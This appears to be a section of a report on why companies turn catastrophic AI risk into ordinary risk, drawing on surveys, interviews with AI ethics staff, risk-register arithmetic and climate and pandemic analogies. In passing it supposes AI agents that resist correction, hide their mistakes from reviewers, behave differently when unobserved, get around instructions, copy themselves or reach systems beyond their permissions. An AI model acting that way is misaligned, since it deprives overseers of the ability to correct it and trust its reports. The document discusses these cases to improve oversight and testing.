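Suppose an insurer's risk manager fears that AI agents will one day resist correction. On the latest AI Index questionnaire, she might tick "autonomous/unintended system actions", "cybersecurity" or "physical safety", but an analyst could not tell her answer from those of people with much more ordinary concerns. If she ticks nothing, she looks like someone who has never thought about the subject.

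A write-in box helps only if respondents use it and researchers publish the answers. Reuel and colleagues included an "other" box in their question about risks. PwC included a "something else" option in its question about benefits but left those answers out of its chart.

Adding "loss of control" to the list would be an improvement, but a tick would need careful interpretation, because people often tick an option that sounds plausible once they see it. A tick also reveals little about whether the company could do anything about the risk. In its second round, EY asked executives to match five AI-related risks with the right controls. Only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average, at 11%. If executives struggle to choose controls for these risks, their recognition of a more unusual one is weak evidence that their company is ready for it. A better survey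 would ask respondents what worries them before showing them any list, and then ask who is responsible for each worry and what that person could do about it.

Survey results about controls depend partly on how the question is worded. In EY's second round, 80% of respondents said their organisation was implementing a process for escalating incidents of unexpected agent behaviour. In the McKinsey survey a few months later, 29% said they were actively mitigating autonomous or unintended actions. The surveys had different samples, but they also asked about different things. A company can have an escalation procedure, which tells staff whom to call after something goes wrong, without having done much to prevent it. Neither answer shows whether anyone could stop an agent that was causing serious harm.

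### What an expert panel said without a list

Since 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have asked a panel of academics and practitioners how far they agree with statements about responsible AI. Panelists explain their answers in their own words, so they are not limited to a list of risks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% disagreed or strongly disagreed with the 2024 statement that organisations are sufficiently expanding their risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks.

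The panelists named the speed of AI development as one obstacle. Teddy Bekele, chief technology officer of the agricultural cooperative Land O'Lakes, said AI was advancing faster than companies could develop ways to manage its risks. Others pointed to the ambiguity of the risks. Sanjay Sarma, a professor at MIT, thought their range was causing "analysis paralysis", and Idoia Salazar of the organisation OdiseIA noted the lack of widely accepted standards for assessing them.

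Panelists disagreed about how much regulation would help. Some expected the EU's AI Act to make companies invest in risk management, as earlier privacy law had done. Tshilidzi Marwala, a United Nations under-secretary-general, argued in effect that companies have a stronger incentive to profit from AI than to address its risks. Ryan Carrier, founder of the organisation ForHumanity, accused some companies of claiming to support risk management while working to subvert standards, which would be a deliberate form of decoupling if he is right.

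All of these obstacles would apply at least as strongly to catastrophic risk. Yet none of the panelists quoted in the article mentions mass harm or loss of control, though they were free to raise either. David Hardoon, chief executive of Aboitiz Data Innovation, argued that most of the risks are not specific to AI. David Polgar, founder of All Tech Is Human, thought people were treating AI as mysteriously new when it mostly poses familiar problems such as copyright and data protection. So missing answer options cannot be the only reason these risks go unmentioned, although the article's editors chose which comments to quote.

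The panel is also small. A year earlier, 63% of panelists had agreed that most responsible AI programs were unprepared for the risks of generative AI, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?* says that panel had 19 members, so the 63% was 12 people. The panelists' comments are more informative than the percentages.

### How the sponsors shape the results

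Accenture, BCG, EY, McKinsey and PwC all sell advice on managing AI, so they gain when a survey persuades executives that they need more advice. The three most recent consultancy surveys have very similar headline findings. PwC calls responsible AI a driver of business value, McKinsey calls AI trust a "business enabler", and EY calls responsible AI a "performance lever" and adds that "the latest data proves it".

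The data support a much weaker claim. PwC asked leaders which benefits organisations *can* gain from responsible AI, but its report presents the answers as evidence that companies are "realizing measurable returns". EY found that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth, but this is a correlation, and profitable, well-run companies might have more money to spend on monitoring.

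McKinsey's result has a similar problem. Organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to report substantial profits from AI, but this may partly reflect their size, because large companies are much more likely to spend that much. In Stanford HAI's figures, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend at least $25 million, while most of those with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million.

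The sponsors' figures on harm are also hard to reconcile. In EY's second round, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, but in the AI Index and McKinsey survey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Different definitions explain some of the difference. EY counted setbacks to sustainability goals, while the other survey used an OECD definition that requires harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment. Even so, it is hard to see how 57% of companies could have suffered from breaking AI rules when so few reported an incident.

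News coverage tends to repeat the sponsor's recommendations along with its numbers. CIO Dive reported EY's loss figures alongside an EY executive's advice that companies put guardrails in place. Software companies commission similar research. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, in which 66% said they trust AI agents. It is natural for a company that sells AI software to ask about trust, but the answers do not show what respondents fear.

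Sponsors do publish unflattering results. Tom Quinn reports on another EY poll, of 500 leaders in the technology sector, in which 85% agreed that getting a product to market quickly matters more than vetting the AI exhaustively. The poll also found that only half of companies gave ethics and governance leaders the authority to halt unsafe projects. Such findings don't hurt a firm that sells governance services, because each weakness is a reason to hire help. Compliance failures and biased models suit this kind of survey because clients recognise these problems and the consultancy can offer to fix them, but it has much less to offer a retailer worried about losing control of a frontier model.

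Commercial interest is only part of the explanation. Reuel, who is at Stanford, and colleagues based their survey on the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI, which grew out of work on ethics in 2018 and 2019. Although they updated those principles for newer technology and consulted experts from academia, governance and industry, their list has no separate option for mass harm, misalignment or loss of control.

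## What happens to a concern that an employee raises inside a company?

Companies usually listen politely to employees who raise an ethical concern about an AI product. Whether anything changes depends largely on how much time or sales the company would lose by acting. Researchers have documented this in interviews with people who work on AI ethics, mostly at technology companies. The interviews were mostly about unfair treatment, unexplained decisions and harmful content. These studies are not about mass harm or loss of control, so they apply to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

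### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest evidence comes from the review by Deng and colleagues. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They kept only peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 that collected data from people working on AI in industry. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have written papers of the kind they reviewed.

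The review describes progress. In studies from before about 2023, motivated individuals typically improvised tests for model bias, often after a public incident. Later studies describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with official roles, as well as steering committees, standard tests and mandatory checklists. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. The researcher Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

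More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Papers from 2019 and 2025 give much the same reasons: pressure for profit and the speed of product releases. Staff say they lack people, time and money, and some fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where the law already requires some care. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, a clear case of decoupling formal policy from practice. The count of 120 includes any paper that mentions the problem, so it shows how common the complaint is but not how badly any one company neglects the work.

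Deng and colleagues do not discuss catastrophic risk, and none of the titles in their reference list mentions it. Their search terms included "safety", "alignment" and "red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses), so the search could have found interviews with staff who work on extreme risks. Judging by their titles, the closest references are a study of people who red-team language models and one on whether safety engineering methods from other industries suit machine learning. One of the review's headings includes the word "misalignment", but it refers to companies' incentives.

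Most of the reviewed studies are also about older, predictive systems rather than generative AI. The review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers should study next. According to the review, researchers have mostly interviewed engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and have given much less attention to compliance officers, lawyers and procurement staff. At a bank or retailer, the second group is the most likely to receive a concern about a supplier's model.

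### Four studies that follow concerns more closely

Four interview studies describe what happens to a concern in more detail. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, followed by a workshop at a machine learning conference. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews in summer 2023 with 16 people at 13 companies, including some in finance, healthcare and manufacturing.

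Nearly all of these interviewees wanted their companies to do more about AI ethics, so if a manager had good reason to reject a concern, we would probably not learn it from the interviewees. Ali and colleagues partly addressed this by interviewing four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The interviews also took place before many companies began using AI agents.

### Who raises a concern, and who hears it

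In 2019, the person raising a concern was often a volunteer. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work outside their official job, and 14 worked alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to be deployed. Interviewees described the subject as taboo at work, and some said their seniority was the only reason managers listened to them.

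By 2023 more people had official roles, but product teams often had no obligation to tell them anything. Ethics staff at the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied spent much of their time building personal relationships with product teams, partly to find out what those teams were planning. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some concerns get lost at the start because the person who notices a problem does not know whom to tell.

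Managers may also believe there is nothing to report. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch. He credited good management. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

A junior employee outside the technology department, such as the payments clerk at the hypothetical bank, has no seniority and no contacts among engineers. Unless the bank has a formal route for such messages and she knows about it, her message will not reach anyone who can assess it.

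### What evidence managers ask for

Once a concern reaches the right people, they ask for proof. Ali and colleagues describe a PhD student, "James", who interned at a large technology company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence linking the platform to real-world harm. To persuade anyone, the evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it, so the company carried on as before.

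Product leaders in Ahlawat and colleagues' study often regarded ethical risks as hypothetical. A product team can forecast how much revenue a new feature will add, but ethics staff can rarely quantify a harm in a comparable way. Even when they succeed in changing a product, they struggle to show what would have happened otherwise, which makes it hard to defend their budget the following year.

Ethics staff also depend on the product team for information. One participant said a product team had not given ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what users would see. The only way to test it properly was to write software that collected its outputs from the outside.

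Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a company will act on a concern either. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts other people's work, but fixing it may take engineers off other projects or remove a popular feature. One participant's team had built a fairness measure into the platform the company used to test product changes, but the participant said that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

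### What happens when a launch date is near

Product teams often consult ethics staff late, for example when they are about to release a trained model. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought in three months before a major launch with the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

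Before a launch, staff usually negotiate over which problems the team must fix first and which can wait for a later release. Product teams tend to plan between two weeks and three months ahead, so they may repeatedly postpone longer projects. They also prefer quick fixes. A participant estimated that they choose "band-aid" solutions nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff are not involved. One company introduced a list of blocked words shortly before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. People inside the companies already knew about some of the faults in generative AI products that made the news after release.

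Companies dilute concerns at several points, including when a team responds to harmful output by blocking certain words. The team can then record that it has dealt with the problem, although blocking words doesn't change the data or the model that produced the output.

Some ethics staff defend releasing a product before fixing everything. They argue that nobody can foresee every problem, and that a company learns a lot from watching how people use its product. This is reasonable if the company can correct its mistakes, for instance by withdrawing a chatbot that gives rude answers. It would be a poor policy for a model that could copy itself to other computers or help someone build a weapon, because withdrawing the model might not undo the harm.

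### Which measure of success a concern has to fit

Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a number such as revenue or monthly users that everyone is supposed to help increase. Ethics staff therefore learn to describe their concerns in terms of that number. Ali and colleagues describe a PhD student they call Kate, who had worked in AI ethics at several companies. She rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

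An ethical concern can be restated well as a product-quality problem, because a speech recognition system that fails for some accents is both unfair and a worse product. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that concerns which fit neither product quality nor regulation were rarely acted on without a public crisis. They call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product that is worth releasing. One engineer wanted to improve local community content on a platform, but the product team objected that such a small amount of content wouldn't affect its main targets. Another participant had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team's goals shifted to legal compliance, after which its work served the company and its regulators more than users.

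Rakova and colleagues had already found similar problems in 2019. Staff had to report their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, measures that often had little to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. Some considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than no metrics.

A concern about misalignment could easily change in the same way. Suppose an engineer worries that an AI agent has learned to hide its mistakes from reviewers. If she presents this as a quality problem, the product team may agree to measure how often the agent makes mistakes. That is useful, but it doesn't test whether the agent hides them. It would be better to propose testing whether the agent behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. This is still a question about quality that a product manager can understand.

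### Who can stop a release

In most of the accounts, the product team makes the final decision. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a dispute over a generative AI product that comes fairly close to the problem of dangerous capabilities. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people could misuse them. The product team refused because it saw allowing them as an exciting feature to sell. It eventually accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system but kept the disputed function.

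Ethics staff do not always want the power to decide. Many of the participants saw their job as giving product teams accurate information. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide because they also have to consider cost and usefulness.

Lawyers have more power. One participant said that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires something, that overrides any disagreement among executives. A few people told Ali and colleagues that their companies required an impact assessment at the start of product development, and that a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards for algorithms are still rare and often lack clear authority, funding or a place in the development process.

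Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop recommended giving a veto to people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, and said that no other consideration should be able to overrule a decision to stop. They did not work out how a company would handle a mistaken veto. If any one of thousands of employees could permanently stop a product, very few products would survive, so a company would probably have to limit the veto to certain people or certain dangers.

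A deployer may have to rely on its supplier to act on a concern. Deng and colleagues point to the "accountability horizon", Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' term for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see who decided what. The supplier may not have access to data on how the model behaves in customers' systems, so a bank that passes on a concern may be sending it to someone who cannot reproduce the problem.

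### What the person who speaks up risks

An employee who spends time on a concern has less time for the work their managers judge. The volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed struggled to get credit for their volunteer work in performance evaluations, and some put their careers at risk by doing it. Ali and colleagues describe a man they call Dave, who started the AI ethics work at his company. He left after realising that if a serious problem arose around a launch, he would be the one to discover it and might have to become a whistleblower without protection.

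Ali and colleagues found that raising concerns was riskier for people from marginalised groups. Their own experience of discrimination often gave them a strong reason to speak up, but they also met more hostility when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

Layoffs and reorganisations can also remove the people who understand a concern. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were laid off, some before the interviews and some afterwards. James had three bosses during a three-month internship because his company kept reorganising its teams. The company can then drop a concern without anyone having decided to, because the new manager has never heard of it.

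Interviews probably miss many of the people with the most to lose. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Deng and colleagues note proposals for raising concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but say it is unclear how journalists, non-profits or others could support them.

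An employee who warns about an unlikely catastrophe takes an additional risk. Suppose the employee correctly estimates that a product has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and persuades the company to delay it. In 98 out of 100 such cases, no disaster would have happened anyway, and the employee will seem to have cost the company money for nothing. A colleague who warns about a biased hiring tool can point to the applicants it has rejected as evidence.

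### What helps a concern survive

The interviewees named several things that had persuaded companies to act, and a catastrophic risk can supply some of them more easily than others.

Regulation was the most effective influence on companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study. It turns a speculative harm into a definite cost, and it can affect what companies do even before it takes effect. A law on catastrophic risk could do the same if it gave a particular company a specific duty. Vague laws are less useful because they let companies largely decide what counts as compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues point to privacy law, where regulators and courts have sometimes accepted the existence of policies and procedures as evidence that a company complied.

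Bad publicity came up in all of Wang and colleagues' interviews. Six participants found a list of other companies' public failures useful, and one said that nothing had worked better. During a public crisis, ethics staff get more control over products, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that the changes they make sometimes last. But one of Wang and colleagues' participants worked at a company that would neither talk about its responsible AI work nor introduce anything visible, in case journalists criticised it.

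Smaller incidents could persuade a company to act before a catastrophe happens. For example, an agent might twice find a way around its instructions without doing much damage. Staff have to record such an incident as a warning of something worse. If they close it as an ordinary software fault, the company loses the best evidence it is likely to get.

Some precautions have a business case. The hypothetical bank's hourly cap on payments, for example, also limits losses from ordinary errors and fraud. Customers can also help. Some practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that work on explaining AI decisions won more support once customers asked for it. A bank that asks its supplier how to stop a malfunctioning agent may likewise help the supplier's safety staff win support. But the business case is weakest for the largest harms. Most of the damage would fall on people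 outside the company, and a company cannot lose more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount would not add to its own losses.

An executive sponsor is probably the easiest of these to find for a catastrophic-risk concern, because a senior leader can act on an argument without waiting for victims or measurements. Executives who shared the ethics teams' goals gave them staff and money, and sometimes supported them against product leaders. But this support lasts only as long as the executive stays and remains interested. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

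### How well the comparison with fairness holds

Concerns about catastrophic risk are likely to fare worse than concerns about fairness. An unfair system harms people now, and researchers can measure how much worse it treats one group than another. Even with these advantages, ethics staff often failed to change products. An employee worried about losing control of an AI system may have no victims to point to, no accepted measurement, and no similar disasters at other companies to cite.

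However, catastrophic-risk concerns have some advantages over fairness concerns. People at companies argue about what fairness means, and engineers who test for it often can't get a clear answer about what score counts as a pass. Nobody needs to debate whether mass death is bad, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely it is and what would reduce the risk. A product team also can't dismiss a catastrophic risk as affecting only a small group of users.

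A concern about catastrophic risk might also go to a security or safety team with more power to stop a launch. Most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees either said their companies had no formal ethics process or contrasted it with the established checks for privacy and security. Many saw privacy and security as examples to follow. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, responsible AI review had become a routine part of product releases, alongside reviews of privacy, accessibility and security. If staff can present a catastrophic risk as a security problem, it may at least get a mandatory review.

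But a team that runs a mandatory review may not have the power to stop a product. Both studies cite earlier research in which security and privacy specialists also relied on sympathetic colleagues inside product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues add that these specialists struggled to change how product teams made decisions. Neither study describes a security or safety team stopping a launch, though this is weak evidence because the researchers mainly interviewed ethics staff. Asking security staff which launches they had tried to stop, and what happened, would be more informative.

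Treating the concern as a security problem could also narrow it. Security reviewers are used to looking for attackers, so they would probably take the risk of a stolen or manipulated model seriously but might not ask what the model could do if nobody attacked it.

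## Why do companies turn extreme risks into ordinary ones?

Companies turn extreme risks into ordinary ones partly because they rank risks by what they themselves could lose, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Managers also prefer risks that fit this year's plan and someone's job description, and they come under pressure to cut work that doesn't make money. Researchers have studied how companies handled climate change, pandemics and employment law, but their findings apply to catastrophic AI risk only by analogy.

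### How a risk register ranks an extreme risk

An imaginary company worth $2 billion uses AI in its products. Each year it faces a 30% chance of a $5 million fine, say for a biased hiring tool. It also faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that does $100 billion of harm to the public. A risk manager can compare the two by multiplying each loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss.

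| Risk | Yearly chance | Total loss | Expected total loss | Most the company can lose | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Disaster | 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million | $2 billion | $200,000 |

If the manager counts everyone's losses, the disaster is nearly seven times as bad as the fine. But the company would go bankrupt after the first $2 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $98 billion. For the company, the fine is therefore seven and a half times as bad as the disaster.

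The reversal also affects spending. Suppose the company could remove either risk for $1 million a year. Removing the fine would save it an average of $1.5 million a year, while removing the disaster would save it $200,000. The company would pay to remove only the fine, even though removing the disaster would spare the public $10 million a year.

Real managers may do better than this, because they also live in the society that would suffer the disaster. An investor with shares in thousands of companies would also want each one to avoid a disaster that damages the others. But an ordinary risk register has no column for either consideration.

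The 1 in 10,000 figure is also a guess. If the true chance could be anything from one in a million to one in 100, the company's expected loss could be anything from $2,000 to $20 million, and the disaster could rank anywhere from the bottom of the register to the top.

### What a scoring grid, a short horizon and a named owner add

Many risk managers don't calculate expected losses at all. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The imaginary company might use these bands:

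| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $1 billion |

The fine scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which multiply to 8. The disaster scores 1 and 5, which multiply to 5, so the fine again ranks higher.

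Counting harm to the public would still leave the disaster ranked below the fine. A loss of $100 billion is in the same top band as a loss of $2 billion, so the disaster's impact score would stay at 5. The lowest likelihood band gives a 1 in 110 chance the same score as a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the disaster would rank below the fine even if it were 90 times as likely. One remedy is to send every risk in the top impact band to the board, however unlikely it is.

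A short time horizon matters most when a risk is growing. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles each year as the company's AI agents become more capable. The total chance is about 0.07% over three years and about 10% over ten. The risk would look negligible to a manager who plans three years ahead, but like an emergency to one who plans ten years ahead. The company's own expected loss from the disaster overtakes its expected loss from the fine in year four, but the grid's likelihood score doesn't rise until year eight, when the yearly chance passes 1%.

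Each entry in the register also needs an owner. The fine is easy to assign, since the head of compliance can have the hiring tool tested and fixed. But nobody at the company controls whether AI causes a disaster, which also depends on the model's developer, other customers and governments. A manager who has to own that entry will want to reword it as something she can control, such as "supplier fails to meet contract terms". This is sensible, because her boss will judge her on whether the risk goes down, but it may remove the original harm from the register.

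### How companies recorded pandemic risk before 2020

The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because companies also overlook rare disasters that would hurt them directly. Before COVID-19, the World Health Organization and others had warned of a serious pandemic, and SARS, swine flu and Ebola had recently broken out. *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk* (MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues, 2021) searched the risk sections of 463 annual reports by the largest US companies and found that only 33% used the word "pandemic". None of the 11 car and car-parts companies mentioned a pandemic, epidemic or outbreak, though US companies bought more than half of their imported car parts from China and Mexico.

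In *Management disclosure of risk factors and COVID-19*, Loughran and McDonald (2023) searched 2,427 US annual reports from 2018 for 18 terms, including "pandemic" and "fear of contagion". They left out healthcare and drug companies, which use such words in their normal business. Only 509 companies, or 21%, used any of the terms. Southwest Airlines warned investors about fires, floods, earthquakes and computer viruses, but not about disease.

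Loughran and McDonald then checked whether the industries that mentioned pandemics most were those whose share prices fell furthest between 3 February and 23 March 2020. The correlation between mentions and returns was slightly positive, at 0.137, whereas accurate warnings would have made it strongly negative. Among restaurants and hotels, 75% had mentioned the risk, but so had 68% of food companies, whose shares held up relatively well. Fewer than 6% of oil companies had mentioned it, and oil shares fell by nearly 60%, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that fall.

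The four companies that used the terms most did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had been worst. This suggests that companies record disasters they have already experienced, and they have not experienced an AI catastrophe.

A company could mention a pandemic without having thought about it in depth. The insurer CNO Financial Group used the word "pandemic" more than any other company in the sample, but did so in a two-paragraph passage that gave no specifics. A company that never used the word may still have had an emergency plan.

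*Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (2020) analysed the same kind of document, with results more favourable to companies. It covered the full risk sections that companies wrote before the pandemic, including ordinary risks. Bad news about the virus lowered the share prices of companies whose filings showed high exposure to travel, traditional shops, aircraft production or energy supply. Many companies had in effect described how a pandemic would hurt them without naming one. However, the researchers already knew what had happened when they drew these connections, and an airline that knows it depends on passengers has not necessarily planned for months without them.

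Managers may also see little reward for disclosing the risk of a rare disaster. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary of research at a German business school, reports that share prices fell at companies that had disclosed the risk of a pandemic when one came. Perhaps these companies disclosed the risk because they were the most exposed to it. But a manager who reads only the headline could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

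### How five companies turned climate change into business as usual

Climate change is a better guide to what happens when a company does take up an extreme risk. Wright and Nyberg (2018) summarise their study of five large corporations in Australia from 2005 to 2015 in *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change*. The companies worked in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, and all had publicly promoted themselves as leaders on climate change. In each company, the initial ambition gave way to ordinary business concerns in three stages.

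In the first stage, framing, senior executives presented climate change as a business issue that their company could help to solve. They talked about innovation, opportunity and "win-win outcomes", and avoided mentioning sacrifice or regulation. Some people inside and outside the companies thought the promises were insincere, and others thought the work would not make enough money.

In the second stage, localising, managers put the idea into practice by saving energy, selling "green" products and setting an internal price on carbon. To show that this was worthwhile, they measured savings on energy bills, sales of the new products and employee satisfaction. These mostly measure what the company gained, so they are little help in judging whether it was doing enough about the climate.

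In the third stage, normalising, the companies scaled back their climate work after more criticism from shareholders, politicians, the media and other managers. New chief executives promised to go "back to basics", the government undid its climate legislation, and new opportunities appeared in fossil fuels. Some companies folded their climate work into vaguer programs on "sustainability" or "resilience". A senior manager at an insurer called the earlier work "a nice thing to have in good times".

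Criticism drove the process because critics kept pointing out that deep cuts in emissions would sometimes reduce profits, which the win-win language had obscured. Executives responded by siding with profits. The original framing probably made that easier, because when a company justifies a precaution as profitable, opponents can undercut that justification by showing that the precaution would reduce profits.

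The study describes how a retreat happens but can't show how common it is. It covers five companies in one country, during a decade when that country reversed its climate policy. Wright and Nyberg also picked companies that were unusually vocal about climate change, and unusual enthusiasm tends to fade whatever the cause. Still, less committed companies would probably have retreated sooner than these, which had staked their reputations on the issue.

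The evidence that companies treat AI in the same way gets thinner at each stage.

| Stage | Climate change | AI counterpart | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Climate action as an opportunity to make money | Responsible AI as a source of business value | Consultancies' reports do this for responsible AI in general; conjecture for catastrophic risk |
| Localising | Energy savings, sales of green products | Concerns restated as product quality or user numbers | Interviews with ethics staff, mostly about fairness; conjecture for catastrophic risk |
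| Normalising | Work wound back after criticism and folded into "resilience" | Misalignment folded into "AI quality", with a smaller budget | Ethics staff describe layoffs and reorganisations; the role of criticism and the effect on catastrophic-risk work are conjecture |

MIT FutureTech found that most deployers have not publicly acknowledged misalignment or dangerous capabilities, so for them even the first stage is conjecture, and they have no commitment to retreat from. The pattern is more relevant to developers that have made public promises about extreme risks. Their retreat would also be harder to detect than a retreat from an emissions pledge. Anyone can compare a company's emissions in tonnes with what it promised, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a company's model causes a catastrophe.

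### Why a program can exist on paper only

A program can stop working even when the company keeps its policy, committee and job titles, because employees can carry on as before. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan gave the classic explanation of this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977).

They argue that organisations set up many of their departments and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Meeting these expectations brings an organisation trust and money and makes it more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly. An organisation that applied them strictly would hamper its own work, and one that checked the results closely would create a public record of its failures.

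Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find a drawback in each. An organisation that refused to adopt the expected procedures would lose support. One that followed them rigidly would cut itself off from outsiders, who would soon notice that it wasn't getting much done. Admitting that the procedures don't work, or promising to reform them later, would discredit the current ones. It is easier to keep the procedures and avoid examining their results closely. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and turn inspections into a ritual. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore data on cure rates.

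None of this requires bad faith. The arrangement depends on people trusting one another to do their jobs, and committed employees often keep things running through informal cooperation. Boards, accreditors and government agencies help maintain it from outside, because they tend to accept credentials and procedures at face value.

The paper is a theoretical argument, and its main examples are schools and hospitals. A company selling goods in a competitive market has much less freedom to ignore results. According to Meyer and Rowan, this freedom depends on how easily others can evaluate what an organisation produces. A bank can check each evening whether its payments went to the right accounts, but it can't check whether its AI policy prevented a catastrophe this year. Their theory would therefore predict more decoupling in work on catastrophic risk than in most of what a company does. No study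 has tested that prediction on AI programs, although MIT FutureTech found vague descriptions of safeguards in company documents, as one would expect if it were true.

### How compliance staff reshape legal duties

A law could in principle close the gap between policy and practice, but companies also help decide what a law means day to day. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in US employment law, tracing the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union employees (*Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, 1990). The civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, and employers responded by giving staff an official way to complain. Employers under more public pressure did this faster, including large employers, those close to the public sector and those with a specialised personnel department.

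A civil rights law may forbid discrimination without spelling out what an employer must do. Personnel managers and lawyers fill the gap with what they know, such as policies, training and grievance procedures with complaint forms. A grievance procedure can protect people, but an employer can also cite it as evidence of obeying the law. Over time, the managers and lawyers come to handle legal rights as management problems, which Edelman (2016) calls the "managerialization" of law in *Working Law*. For example, a manager may treat a complaint of racial discrimination as a personality clash and settle it by moving someone to another team.

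Judges then see the same procedures in case after case and begin to treat them as signs of compliance. In 1998 the US Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as part of an employer's defence in some harassment cases. By then, the companies that the law was meant to control had helped define what counted as compliance.

Regulators may also help turn extreme risks into ordinary ones, a possibility that *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) examines. Staff with no formal compliance role may contribute too. *Dismantling Managerial Values* (2019), a case study of the French nuclear industry, found that purchasing managers brought a financial view of the company into compliance decisions. Everybody in that industry accepts that a catastrophe is possible, so awareness of the danger evidently doesn't keep commercial priorities out. Purchasing staff also matter for AI, since they usually negotiate the deployer's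 contract for a frontier model.

The same could happen to a duty to assess catastrophic risk from AI. Lawyers would ask what document proves that the company made an assessment, a consultant would supply a template, and staff would fill it in every year. Even if the template were thorough, the company would have learned to produce assessments, which is easier than reducing the risk. This is still conjecture for catastrophic risk. The closest evidence from AI is one interviewee's account of a team that set out to explain AI decisions to users but ended up serving legal compliance.

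People disagree about why companies adopt procedures that change so little. The companies may mainly want to look compliant, or they may mean well but not know what works. Better research on which controls reduce AI risks would help well-meaning companies a lot, but if a company cares mainly about appearances, someone outside it has to test the controls.

### When turning an extreme risk into an ordinary one helps

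Companies handle ordinary risks much better than extreme ones, so restating an extreme risk as an ordinary one can be a good thing. A board could discuss human extinction regularly without making it any less likely. If somebody restates part of that concern as "an agent gains access to systems it has no permission to use", an engineer can get a budget, limit the agent's access and test whether the limits hold.

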